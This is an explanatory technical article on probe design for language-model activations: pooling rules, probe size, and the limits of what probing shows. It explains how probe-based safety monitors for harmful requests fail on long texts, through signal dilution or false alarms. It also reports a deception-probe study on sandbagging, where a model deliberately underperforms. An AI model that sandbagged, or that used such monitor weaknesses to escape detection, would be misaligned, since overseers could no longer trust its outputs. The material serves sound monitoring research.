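# Probe design: pooling, probe size and what a probing result shows about a model

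## What a probe is and why its design matters

A probe, or diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal vectors to find out what those vectors contain. The network's weights stay frozen while the probe trains. If a probe can tell from a language model's internal vectors whether a film review is favourable, then those vectors contain something that correlates with the review's sentiment. Researchers have also probed for parts of speech, grammar, truthfulness and emotion. Companies use probes as monitors too, since the model already produces the vectors and the probe adds little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and Google has deployed probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini.

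A probe used as a monitor mainly has to give the right answer. Right answers alone don't support a claim about the model, because the probe is also trained and may compute part of the answer itself. How far the probe's score reflects the model depends a good deal on how the probe combines the many vectors the model produces for a text, and on how large the probe is.

### Tokens, layers and token vectors

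A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Current models have anywhere from 30 or fewer layers to 80 or more, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026). After each layer, the model has one vector of d numbers for every token, called the token vector, where d is typically several thousand.

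In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing vector. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the vector after any layer therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. So the identity of the word may still be readable deep inside the network, along with whatever the model has computed about it.

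In models that generate text, attention lets each token's vector draw only on that token and the ones before it. The word "bank" therefore gets a different vector after "the river" than after "the savings". The last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

### Training and testing a probe

The researcher picks a model, a layer and a property, and gathers texts with known labels. Each text goes through the frozen model once, and the researcher saves the token vectors at the chosen layer. A text of n tokens yields a table of d × n numbers. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from these numbers, adjusting the probe's weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −log p, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The researcher scores the trained probe on held-out texts, which were not used in training. Careful researchers keep a third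 set, the validation set, for choosing the layer and other settings. Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one of the three sets, and made the test prompts different in kind from the training prompts.

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) followed this procedure with three Llama models of one to eight billion parameters. One of their datasets, drawn from film reviews, had 6,920 sentences for training and 1,821 for testing. Their best probes distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers.

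As Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, such a number depends on both the model and the probe, and on the data each was trained on.

Four measures recur in this literature:

- Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe labels correctly.
- The false positive rate is the share of texts without the property that the probe flags anyway.
- The false negative rate is the share of texts with the property that the probe misses.
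- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) is the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Accuracy and the two error rates depend on the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes", but AUROC does not. Kramár and colleagues wanted their probe to almost never flag harmless requests, so they chose a threshold using a formula that weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

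Accuracy can make a classifier look better than it is when one label is rare. Hazenoot and colleagues used sentences from company reports and news articles that experts had labeled as being about corporate governance or not. A simple classifier whose only input was the share of a sentence that matched a list of 16 governance terms reached 74.1% accuracy, but it found just 7.1% of the governance sentences.

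### Linear and MLP probes

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For a vector h, weights w and constant b:

score(h) = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The logistic function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. For more than two labels, the probe has one set of weights per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of vectors, and the score depends only on how far h lies along that direction.

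An MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") puts one or more hidden layers in between. With one hidden layer of m units:

score(h) = u · g(W h + c) + b

Here W is a table of m × d weights, c holds m constants and u holds m further weights. The function g is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It lets the probe respond to combinations of coordinates, because without g the formula would reduce to a linear probe. The MLP probe also has many more weights to fit. For token vectors of 4,096 numbers and a yes/no label, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers. An MLP probe with 50 hidden units, the size that *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) settled on, has 204,901.

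The case for linear probes goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the term "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They studied networks that classify images. The last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to transform the data into a form that a linear classifier can separate. A linear probe at an intermediate layer measures how separable the data has become by that point. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on new images fell at nearly every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

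Alain and Bengio explained this by arguing that the form of the information changes from layer to layer. The amount can't increase, because information theory says a layer can only pass on or lose what it received. To illustrate, they printed a picture of a lion next to the same picture in hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the lion in time to react.

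Alain and Bengio also had a practical reason for using linear probes. Fitting one is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. A low score therefore reflects the vectors and not an unlucky training run. Multi-layer probes lose this property, and Alain and Bengio thought it "premature" to use them. They also warned that even a linear probe can overfit if its input has too many coordinates.

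### Why whole texts need pooling

Both formulas take one vector of d numbers. That suits a property of a single word, such as its part of speech, because the researcher can give the probe that word's token vector. But sentiment belongs to a whole review, which has one vector per token. At 4,096 numbers per vector, concatenating them gives about 41,000 numbers for a ten-token review and 4.1 million for a thousand-token review, so no single set of weights fits both. The longest test prompts of Kramár and colleagues had just over a million tokens.

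A step called pooling therefore has to combine a varying number of token vectors into one vector of fixed size, or combine scores computed from them into one score. If the output is a vector, it is called the pooled vector. The pooling rule can be fixed in advance, such as taking the last token's vector, averaging all the vectors, or keeping the largest value of each coordinate across tokens. It can also be learned, as in an attention probe, which computes a weight for each token from that token's own vector.

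The pooling rule affects what evidence reaches the classifier. Di Palma and colleagues give the example of two sentences that say the speaker is happy, one at its end and the other at its beginning. A probe that reads only the last token depends on the model having carried the word's meaning forward. A probe that averages all the token vectors doesn't depend on this, but its result is harder to interpret because averaging combines evidence from separate positions that the model itself may never have combined. Even if each token vector recorded only its own word, the average would still show how often each word occurs, and word frequencies predict sentiment fairly well.

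### Credit for a good score

Suppose a probe detects sentiment in held-out reviews with 95% accuracy. The model may have computed the sentiment as it processed the text and stored the result in its vectors. Or the vectors may only preserve the words, and the probe may have learned from the labelled examples that "superb" is positive and "tedious" is negative. Testing on held-out reviews does not distinguish these explanations, because a learned word list works on new reviews too. Hewitt and Liang (2019) focus on this ambiguity in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They point out that if the vectors preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

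Hazenoot and colleagues' best probe, which combined linear classifiers from nearly all layers of a frozen model, recognised sentences about the environment with 95.1% accuracy. A classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs, weighted by rarity, reached 88.3%. On governance, the probe reached 86.3% and the word-count classifier 85.6%, a gap smaller than the probe's margin of error of about 1.5 points. The probe's accuracy on governance is therefore almost no evidence that the model computes anything about the topic, though it may well do so.

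Alain and Bengio found a related puzzle in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before training, when the network's weights were still random, probes inside it had an error of 2%, compared with 8% for a probe at the input. The random transformations alone had made the images easier for a probe to classify.

A larger probe makes it more plausible that the probe did the computing. A made-up case shows why. Let a vector have two coordinates: a is +1 for a favourable adjective and −1 for an unfavourable one, and n is +1 if the word "not" stands before the adjective and −1 if it does not. The vector records the words and leaves the sentiment of the phrase unresolved. A linear probe would have to give "good" and "not bad" positive scores, and "bad" and "not good" negative ones. But the scores of "good" and "not bad" add up to 2b, and so do the scores of "bad" and "not good", and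 2b cannot be both positive and negative. So the linear probe fails. An MLP probe with two hidden units succeeds:

score = ReLU(a − n) + ReLU(n − a) − 1

This gives +1 for "good" and "not bad" and −1 for the other two. The probe computed the effect of negation, which the vector did not contain. If the linear probe had succeeded on all four phrases, the vector would already have had to contain the combined result.

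More weights also let a probe memorise arbitrary labels, a danger that Hewitt and Liang measure with control tasks. A small probe can still mislead, as the word-count classifier above was linear. Researchers disagree about whether smaller is better, because a small probe can miss a property that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

### Extraction, ease and use

Much confusion about probes comes from running together three claims of different strength.

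**The property can be extracted.** This means that some probe predicts the property from the vectors better than chance. It is a weak claim, since the property can usually be predicted from the text itself too. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is "computable from" the vectors and one that the vectors encode in any meaningful sense.

**The property is easy to extract.** A simple probe can recover it, or a probe can learn to recover it from few examples. Alain and Bengio used their probes to measure this ease of extraction, which is evidence about the form in which the model holds the information.

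A probe's score, however high, cannot show that the model uses a property, meaning that later layers rely on it to produce the output. Belinkov attributes this limit to the fact that the model and the probe are trained separately, and the probe's training doesn't involve the model's own predictions. To get evidence of use, researchers have to intervene by changing the vectors and checking whether the output changes.

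Such evidence exists for sentiment. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that removed a single sentiment direction from a model's vectors while the model classified film-review sentences. The model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model had evidently stored the sentiment of the surrounding words at the commas and used it later.

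A probe can also score well when removing the information it uses has a much smaller effect on the model. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, took eight emotion directions, such as joy and anger, from two small Qwen models. Probes that saw only a text's eight scores along these directions predicted the sentiment of tweets with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy. The researchers then removed the whole space of emotion directions from the models' vectors. This lowered the models' accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions that changed the vectors by a matched amount. On film-review sentences the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A small effect does not prove that the model ignores the information, because, as Barez and colleagues note, a model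 may hold the same information in more than one place and still perform well after losing one copy.

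## Last-token, mean and maximum pooling

With a fixed pooling rule, only the classifier has weights to train. In the formulas below, a text has n token vectors h₁, h₂, …, h_n, and s_t = w · h_t + b is the score a linear probe gives to token t.

### The rules and what they assume

Last-token pooling keeps the final vector and discards the rest:

score = w · h_n + b

Last-token pooling assumes that the final token's vector contains the relevant evidence from the whole text. Only the final position can draw on every token, which is why *Follow the Features* (2026), a paper on selecting training data for language models, prefers it to the mean. But language models learn to predict the next token, so the vector at a closing full stop may mostly hold information that helps begin the next sentence.

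In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They appended a question to each prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and read the vector at the end of the question. Because the model has to process this extra text, they estimate that the method adds roughly 3% to the model's own computation, compared with 0.1% for a probe that uses mean pooling.

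Mean pooling gives every token the same weight:

pooled vector = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n) / n

Mean pooling suits evidence spread through the text, such as tone. It ignores the order of the vectors, so the probe can use word order only if the vectors already encode it.

"Maximum pooling" can mean two things. In one version, the probe scores every token and keeps the highest score:

score = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_n)

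Taking the highest score that the probe gives any token assumes that one token can be enough to determine the result. Hazenoot and colleagues instead took the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens and gave the resulting vector to the probe. The two methods can produce different scores. For example, if two tokens have vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe has weights (1, 1) and b = 0, each token scores 2, so the maximum score is 2. The coordinate maximum is (2, 2), which is neither token's vector, and it scores 4. Hazenoot and colleagues note that the coordinate maximum strengthens signals that appear in only a few tokens but is more sensitive to outliers than the mean. It worked best on their social and governance tasks, while the last token did better on the environmental task, the easiest of the three.

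Two further rules look for a stretch of high-scoring tokens. Cunningham and colleagues introduced the exponential moving average, which updates a running score at each token:

E_t = α s_t + (1 − α) E_{t−1}, with E₀ = 0

score = max(E₁, E₂, …, E_n)

They set α to 0.5, so the current token has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. The latest four tokens together have 15/16 of the weight. They apply the logistic function to each token's score before averaging, so s_t is a probability, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores.

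The maximum of rolling means gives equal weight to all tokens in a window of T tokens, slides the window along the text and keeps the highest average:

score = max over i of (s_i + s_{i+1} + … + s_{i+T−1}) / T

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used a window of 40 tokens. A window of that length suits evidence that fills a sentence or two, whereas the moving average with α = 0.5 responds to evidence only a few words long.

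### Averaging vectors and averaging scores

Some researchers define mean pooling as averaging the vectors and then scoring the result. Others, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), score every token and then average the scores. For a linear probe the two definitions are equivalent. Multiplication by w distributes over the sum, and the average of n copies of b is b:

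w · [(h₁ + … + h_n) / n] + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · h_n + b)] / n = (s₁ + … + s_n) / n

With mean pooling, the researcher needs to store only one averaged vector per text during training. The same weights can later score each token separately, so the researcher can colour each token by how much it contributed to the result.

The identity depends on the probe being linear. It fails for the previous section's MLP probe for negation, ReLU(a − n) + ReLU(n − a) − 1, where n marks the word "not". Suppose a text has one token with the vector for "good", (1, −1), and one with the vector for "not bad", (−1, 1). The probe scores each of them +1, so the average score is +1 and the text counts as favourable. If we average the vectors first, we get (0, 0), which the probe scores −1, so the same text counts as unfavourable.

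"MLP probe with mean pooling" can refer to two different probes, and Kramár and colleagues' paper describes both. The text applies the MLP to the pooled vector, while the formula applies it to each token vector and averages the outputs. The difference affects how much of a result to credit to the model rather than the probe. An MLP applied to each token separately can combine only what the model has already brought together in one vector, while one applied to the average can also combine evidence from tokens far apart.

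### What happens in long texts

A mean can drown a strong signal. Suppose that one token in a text scores +10 and every other token scores −0.1. The mean score is

[10 − 0.1(n − 1)] / n = −0.1 + 10.1/n

Suppose one token in a text scores +10, every other token scores −0.1, and the probe flags the text if the mean is above zero. With 10 tokens the mean is +0.91, so the probe flags the text. With 1,000 tokens the mean is about −0.09, so the probe misses it. The mean is zero at 101 tokens and negative for anything longer. A lower threshold helps only a little, because in a text of n tokens the strong token raises the mean by just 10.1/n above that of a text in which every token scores −0.1. At 10,000 tokens that is about 0.001, and ordinary variation between harmless texts can easily be larger.

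Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores makes the dilution worse in this example. The logistic function caps the strong token's contribution at 1 and turns each −0.1 into about 0.475. The average probability falls below one half once there are 22 or more tokens.

Maximum pooling over scores avoids dilution, since the strong token scores +10 in a text of any length. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose that each token of a harmless text has a probability of 0.0001 of scoring above the threshold by accident, independently of the others. The probability that at least one token does so is

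1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

With maximum pooling, one high-scoring token is enough to flag a text. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a harmless text of 100 tokens and about 63% for one of 10,000. To keep false alarms at 1% for the longer text, the researcher would have to raise the threshold until only about one harmless token in a million exceeded it, and the probe would then miss weaker signs of real harm. Neighbouring tokens share their context, so accidental high scores probably come in clusters and fewer texts would contain one than if tokens were independent, but the risk still grows with length.

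The windowed rules fall between these extremes. In the dilution example, the moving average reaches about 4.95 at the strong token, and a rolling mean over 40 tokens reaches (10 − 3.9)/40, or about 0.15. Both values are positive however long the text is. The rolling mean is much harder to trigger by accident. With a threshold of zero and a background of −0.1, an isolated token needs a score above 3.9 to trigger it, but only above 0.1 to trigger the moving average. Both rules still take a maximum over more positions as the text grows.

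Cunningham and colleagues compared the moving average with the mean by training both probes identically on averaged vectors and changing only how they read a new prompt. They measured how many harmful prompts each probe caught at false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest separate language model they tested, which used about 0.6% as much compute as the model it guarded. With the moving average, the probe ranked between separate models that used 2% and 9% as much. The probe that read the end of an appended question did about as well as the moving average. Kramár and colleagues saw both methods fail on very long prompts, where their mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of attacks and their moving-average probe flagged 14% of harmless traffic.

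### Comparisons of the last token and the mean

For texts of moderate length, the evidence does not favour one pooling rule everywhere. In the broadest comparison, *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules on three models of seven to nine billion parameters, using linear probes to recognise 17 properties of a passage, such as an academic tone or hedged wording. Averaged over properties and models, the mean had an AUROC of 0.770, the last token 0.764 and the maximum 0.748. The first token was at chance because it is only a marker for the start of the text.

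These averages hide larger differences between the rules, because six properties were so easy that nearly any sensible rule worked and five were so hard that every rule stayed near chance. On the properties in between, the best rule, a windowed scheme that averaged 0.780 overall, beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The order of the simple rules also depended on the model. The last token beat the mean in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.777 to 0.767, but the mean scored higher in Mistral-7B, 0.768 to 0.751. Nearly all the passages had between 300 and 500 tokens, so we can learn little from these results about dilution in long texts.

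The gap can be far larger on a single task. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) reports that on a banking classification task with Qwen2.5-14B, averaging reached 85.4% accuracy and the last token only 34.5%. When the task was to predict the next token, the last token reached 91.0% and the average 53.9%. These results fit the concern that the last token's vector mainly holds information for predicting the next token.

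The choice of tokens to average also matters. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 picture captions and asked it to imagine each scene. They checked whether captions with similar vectors belonged to pictures that an image model also represented as similar. On their measure of agreement, the average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the average over the prompt. The generated-token average scored higher than any individual generated token, but the prompt average scored no higher than the best late prompt tokens.

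This is probably because an average over a prompt includes vectors that the model computed before it had read the important words, whereas generated tokens all come after the complete prompt. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the captions and pictures, the benefit of averaging disappeared, so it does not come merely from smoothing out noise. They compared similarities and did not train probes, but the result suggests that a mean over a model's response may behave quite differently from a mean over the user's prompt. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black to White Performance Boost* likewise reports that, for probes that detect deception in responses, averaging over the full response worked better than reading single tokens.

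McKenzie and colleagues also found that how well a pooling method works depends on where the evidence lies. They trained probes on artificial examples to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and tested them on conversations from other sources. The last-token probe did consistently poorly, while the mean-pooled probe was among the best. They attribute this to the task, since judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation. Maximum and rolling-maximum pooling did nearly as well as mean pooling on one medical dataset, where they suspect that specific words were enough to identify the high-stakes conversations.

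### Fitting at one position and reading at another

A researcher can fit a direction to one kind of vector and then apply it to another. The moving-average probe, for example, learns from averaged vectors and then scores single tokens. This is possible because all the vectors have the same d coordinates, but training does not guarantee that a score means the same thing for a single token as for an average.

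Suppose every training text ends in a full stop, and the probe learns to score the final vector +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The probe might also give +3 to any number, whatever the review's opinion. Training on last tokens doesn't correct this, because no training text ends in a number. If the researcher then scores every token and keeps the maximum, every review that mentions a price gets at least 3, and the probe ranks reviews by whether they contain numbers.

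A probe fitted on averages may be unreliable on individual tokens. By the identity above, the training penalty depends only on each text's average token score. Training therefore treats two tokens that score +5 and −5 the same as two tokens that score 0, even though the maximum is 5 in the first case and 0 in the second. For the same reason, a high score on one token of a coloured text shows that the token raised the average, but not that the probe can recognise the property in that token alone. In the deception benchmark, for example, probes detected deception well in whole responses but poorly in individual statements.

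Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much performance drops when the reading position changes. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The truthfulness data were 5,882 true and false answers to 817 questions, and the sentiment data were the first 120 words of each of 2,000 Yelp reviews. They computed each direction from the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, adjusted for how widely the vectors vary within a class. They fitted the directions on half of the data, chose the strength of the adjustment on a quarter and tested on the last quarter.

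In their main method, they fitted and read the direction at the last token. For the maximum, they kept the directions fitted at the last token but scored every token of the answer or review and took the highest score. For the mean, they averaged the vectors and used the averages both to fit new directions and to read them. The table gives the AUROC of the last-token reading and the change under each alternative. An asterisk marks a change that remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

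| Property | Model | Last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

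Maximum pooling did worse than the last token in all six cases. Sadeghi and Becker conclude only that a direction fitted at the last token does not carry over well to every token. A direction fitted to individual tokens throughout the text might do better with maximum pooling, but they did not try one. They did try directions fitted on averages and used with maximum pooling, and these never beat the last token either.

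Mean pooling changed the sentiment results only slightly, which fits the idea that the choice of pooling should depend on where the evidence appears in the text. Sentiment runs through a whole review, so averaging doesn't hurt the probe and may help slightly. For truthfulness, averaging lowered the AUROC in all three models, significantly in two.

Cunningham and colleagues succeeded in reading a mean-trained probe token by token, while taking the maximum made results worse on the 120-word reviews. This difference is probably due more to text length than to their moving average, which smooths the scores a little and may help. Averaging dilutes the signal little in a short review, so switching to the maximum creates a mismatch with training and brings almost no benefit. In a long prompt with a short harmful passage, averaging can dilute the signal so much that an imperfect token score works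 better.

### A deception probe that depended on the tokens averaged

In a 2026 experiment posted on an online forum, the choice of tokens changed how well a deception probe appeared to work. The experimenter had earlier trained linear probes to separate honest from deceptive responses in role-playing dialogues. The probes were then tested in a different setting, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers questions badly. In five models of one to nine billion parameters, the probes ranked the deceptive responses below the honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

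One possible cause was the difference in format between the role-playing responses, which were free dialogue, and the sandbagging responses, which were structured answers to multiple-choice questions. The probes averaged over the whole response. The follow-up therefore compared separate probes for two pooling rules, the mean over the full response and the mean over its last four tokens. It tested both probes on the original sandbagging responses and on versions shortened to a fixed sentence that stated only the selected answer.

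The experimenter explored the design on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and chose the four-token window from the Llama results. The experimenter froze the protocol before the main test on Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been used to design the follow-up. The probes were trained on 287 role-playing responses, and the test used 912 sandbagging responses in both versions.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
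|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The fixed sentence raised the AUROC under one rule and lowered it under the other. The difference between the two changes was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter later found that the code had split some training responses incorrectly, and correcting this changed the difference to 0.395. Even without the fixed sentence, the choice of tokens changed the probe's ranking from strongly reversed to slightly better than chance. A researcher who reported only the model, the layer and the AUROC would omit the choice of tokens, which determines whether the probe's ranking appears reversed.

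The experiment does not establish that format caused the original reversal. The fixed sentence removed the reasoning that the honest and deceptive labels were based on, so it changed much more than the format. Removing only the formatting tags had made no meaningful difference in the exploratory tests, and in Gemma the fixed sentence barely changed the full-response result. The main test covered one small model, from the same family as the one used to choose the window. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, rather than any of the small models, had written the responses. The labels were also easy to guess without a probe, since a score based only on each item's question set reached an AUROC of 0.946.

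## Attention pooling

Researchers who use last-token, mean or max pooling decide before training which tokens will count. An attention probe instead learns this from the labelled texts while it learns to classify them.

### The single-head attention probe

A single-head attention probe has a query vector q and a value vector v, each of d numbers, and a constant b. It computes a score in four steps.

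1. It multiplies each token vector by the query vector, which gives the token's logit: a_t = q · h_t
2. It turns the logits into positive weights that sum to 1, using softmax: α_t = exp(a_t) / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_n)]
3. It averages the token vectors with these weights: pooled vector = α₁h₁ + … + α_n h_n
4. It applies the value vector: score = v · (pooled vector) + b

If three tokens have logits of 2, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the first token gets 79% of the weight and the other two get just under 11% each. Only differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the weights unchanged. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

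As with the mean, the probe can score first and average afterwards:

score = α₁(v · h₁) + … + α_n(v · h_n) + b

Each token has a logit, which determines its attention weight, and a value score v · h_t, which is what it contributes. Both are linear in the token's vector h_t, but the probe as a whole is not, because it multiplies the value scores by attention weights that also depend on the vectors.

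With attention pooling, the probe loses the convexity that Alain and Bengio valued in linear probes, so the result of training can depend on the starting values. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* therefore trains three probes from different starting points and averages their scores. Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes and kept the one that did best on validation data.

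Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReLope*, used an attention probe to predict whether a model had answered a question about an image correctly. They started the query vector near zero, so that training began close to mean pooling and moved away from it only as needed to fit the labels. They also divided each logit by √d, where d is the number of entries in each vector (for 4,096 entries, √d is 64). Without this division, the dot products of high-dimensional vectors can be so large that softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token from the start, which is then hard to change through training. The division doesn't limit what the probe can represent, since a proportionally larger query vector would cancel it.

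### Several heads, a position bias and an MLP

A pair of query and value vectors is called a head. A probe with H heads computes H separate sets of weights and adds up the results:

score = Σ_h Σ_t α_{h,t} (v_h · h_t) + b

A probe with two attention heads can do some tasks that a probe with one head cannot. Suppose token vectors have one coordinate, +1 for praise and −1 for criticism, and the probe must find reviews containing both. In a review of pure praise, all the vectors are equal, so the pooled vector is +1 whatever the weights. Pure criticism gives −1, and a mixed review gives something in between. A single-head probe therefore scores the mixed review between the two pure ones, and no threshold can separate it from both.

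A head with query 5 and value 1 puts nearly all its weight on praise if there is any and outputs about +1. Otherwise it outputs −1. A head with query −5 and value −1 does the same for criticism. For short reviews, the sum of the two outputs is about 2 if the review is mixed and 0 if it is all praise or all criticism.

Shabalin and Belrose of EleutherAI (2025), a research group, published a multi-head probe that also takes account of a token's position. It adds a learned slope m, one per head, times the position:

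a_t = q · h_t + m t

They adapted this from ALiBi, a method some language models use to make attention fade with distance. A positive slope favours late tokens and a negative one favours early tokens. The effect grows with the length of the text. With m = 0.001, the last token of a 100-token text counts 1.1 times as much as the first, other things being equal. In a text of 10,000 tokens, it counts about 22,000 times as much. If training on short texts leaves the slope almost undetermined, that slope could still decide the result on a long text.

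Kramár and colleagues added an MLP that transforms each token vector before the heads see it:

y_t = MLP(h_t)

score = Σ_h Σ_t α_{h,t} (v_h · y_t) + b, with logits q_h · y_t

All heads share the MLP, so both the logits and the value scores can depend on combinations of coordinates within a token's vector.

### One query instead of every pair

The attention layers inside a language model use the same softmax but do much more computation. Each layer computes a query from every token's vector, compares it with a "key" vector computed from each token that the query's token can draw on, and produces a new vector for every position (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024, *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*). In a model that generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so n tokens require n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head, or about 50 million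 for 10,000 tokens.

An attention probe has one query per head, which is the same for every text and position. For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head computes 10,000 logits and produces one vector. EleutherAI describes this as cross-attention with a single learned query token.

A token's attention logit depends only on its own vector and, with a position bias, its position, which limits what the probe can compute without the model's help. If the word "it" matters only when it refers to a weapon, the probe can give "it" extra weight in those cases only if the model has already encoded that reference in the vector for "it". A full self-attention layer could also use the vector of the earlier noun.

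The single query also lets the probe run with little compute while a model is writing. For each new token, the monitor adds exp(a_t)(v · h_t) to one running total and exp(a_t) to another. The first total divided by the second is the current score before the constant is added. Kramár and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't have to recompute anything for earlier tokens.

### The fixed rules as limiting cases

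If the query vector is zero and there is no position bias, every logit is 0, so every weight is 1/n and the probe is a mean-pooled linear probe.

If the query vector is zero and the slope m is positive, each token gets e^m times the weight of the one before it. In a long text, the last token then gets about 1 − e^(−m) of the total weight, which is 99.3% for m = 5 and approaches 100% as m grows. With m = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, counting back from the last token. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5, read at the end of the text, has the same weights.

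The maximum appears when the query vector points the same way as the value vector. The tokens with the highest value scores then also have the highest logits. McKenzie and colleagues built a "softmax probe" on this principle, with a single vector θ that does both jobs:

q = θ/φ and v = θ

The constant φ, called the temperature, sets how strongly the weights favor high-scoring tokens. For three tokens with value scores of 3, 1 and 0, the mean is 1.33. The softmax probe gives 1.65 with φ = 5, the setting McKenzie and colleagues used, and 2.96, nearly the maximum, with φ = 0.5.

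The softmax probe always gives the least weight to the tokens that are the strongest evidence against the property. An attention probe with separate vectors does not have this restriction. In a monitor for dangerous requests, it could give heavy weight to a phrase that shows the request is harmless, which would lower the score.

Training may not find a pooling rule even when the probe can imitate it. On one group of datasets, EleutherAI's eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though they could have reproduced last-token pooling with a steep enough position slope.

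### What attention adds to the mean

Averaging can destroy information, as a small example shows. The task is to tell whether a reviewer liked a film, and each token vector has two coordinates, A and B. A is 1 if the token describes the film and 0 if it describes something else, such as the cinema. B is +1 for praise and −1 for criticism.

- Text 1 praises the film and criticises the cinema: (1, 1), (0, −1)
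- Text 2 criticises the film and praises the cinema: (1, −1), (0, 1)

Both texts average to (0.5, 0), so a classifier of any size must give the same answer for both if its only input is the average.

Now take an attention probe with query (5, 0), value (0, 1) and b = 0. In each text the film token has a logit of 5 and the cinema token a logit of 0, so the film token gets a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 1), or 0.993. The scores are

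Text 1: 0.993 × 1 + 0.007 × (−1) ≈ +0.99

Text 2: 0.993 × (−1) + 0.007 × 1 ≈ −0.99

Attention is not the only way to do this. An MLP can compute A × B for each token before the averaging. For the four vectors here, two hidden units are enough:

A × B = ReLU(A + B − 1) − ReLU(A − B − 1)

The MLP outputs +1 for the film token in text 1 and −1 in text 2, and 0 for the cinema token in both, so the averages are +0.5 and −0.5. The same MLP would fail if applied after averaging.

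| Method | Text 1 | Text 2 | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean vector, then any classifier | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | No |
| Largest value of each coordinate, then any classifier | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | No |
| Highest token score, with weights (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Attention, with query (5, 0) and value (0, 1) | +0.99 | −0.99 | Yes |
| MLP on each token, then the mean | +0.5 | −0.5 | Yes |

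Last-token pooling would separate these two texts as well, but only because both happen to mention the cinema last.

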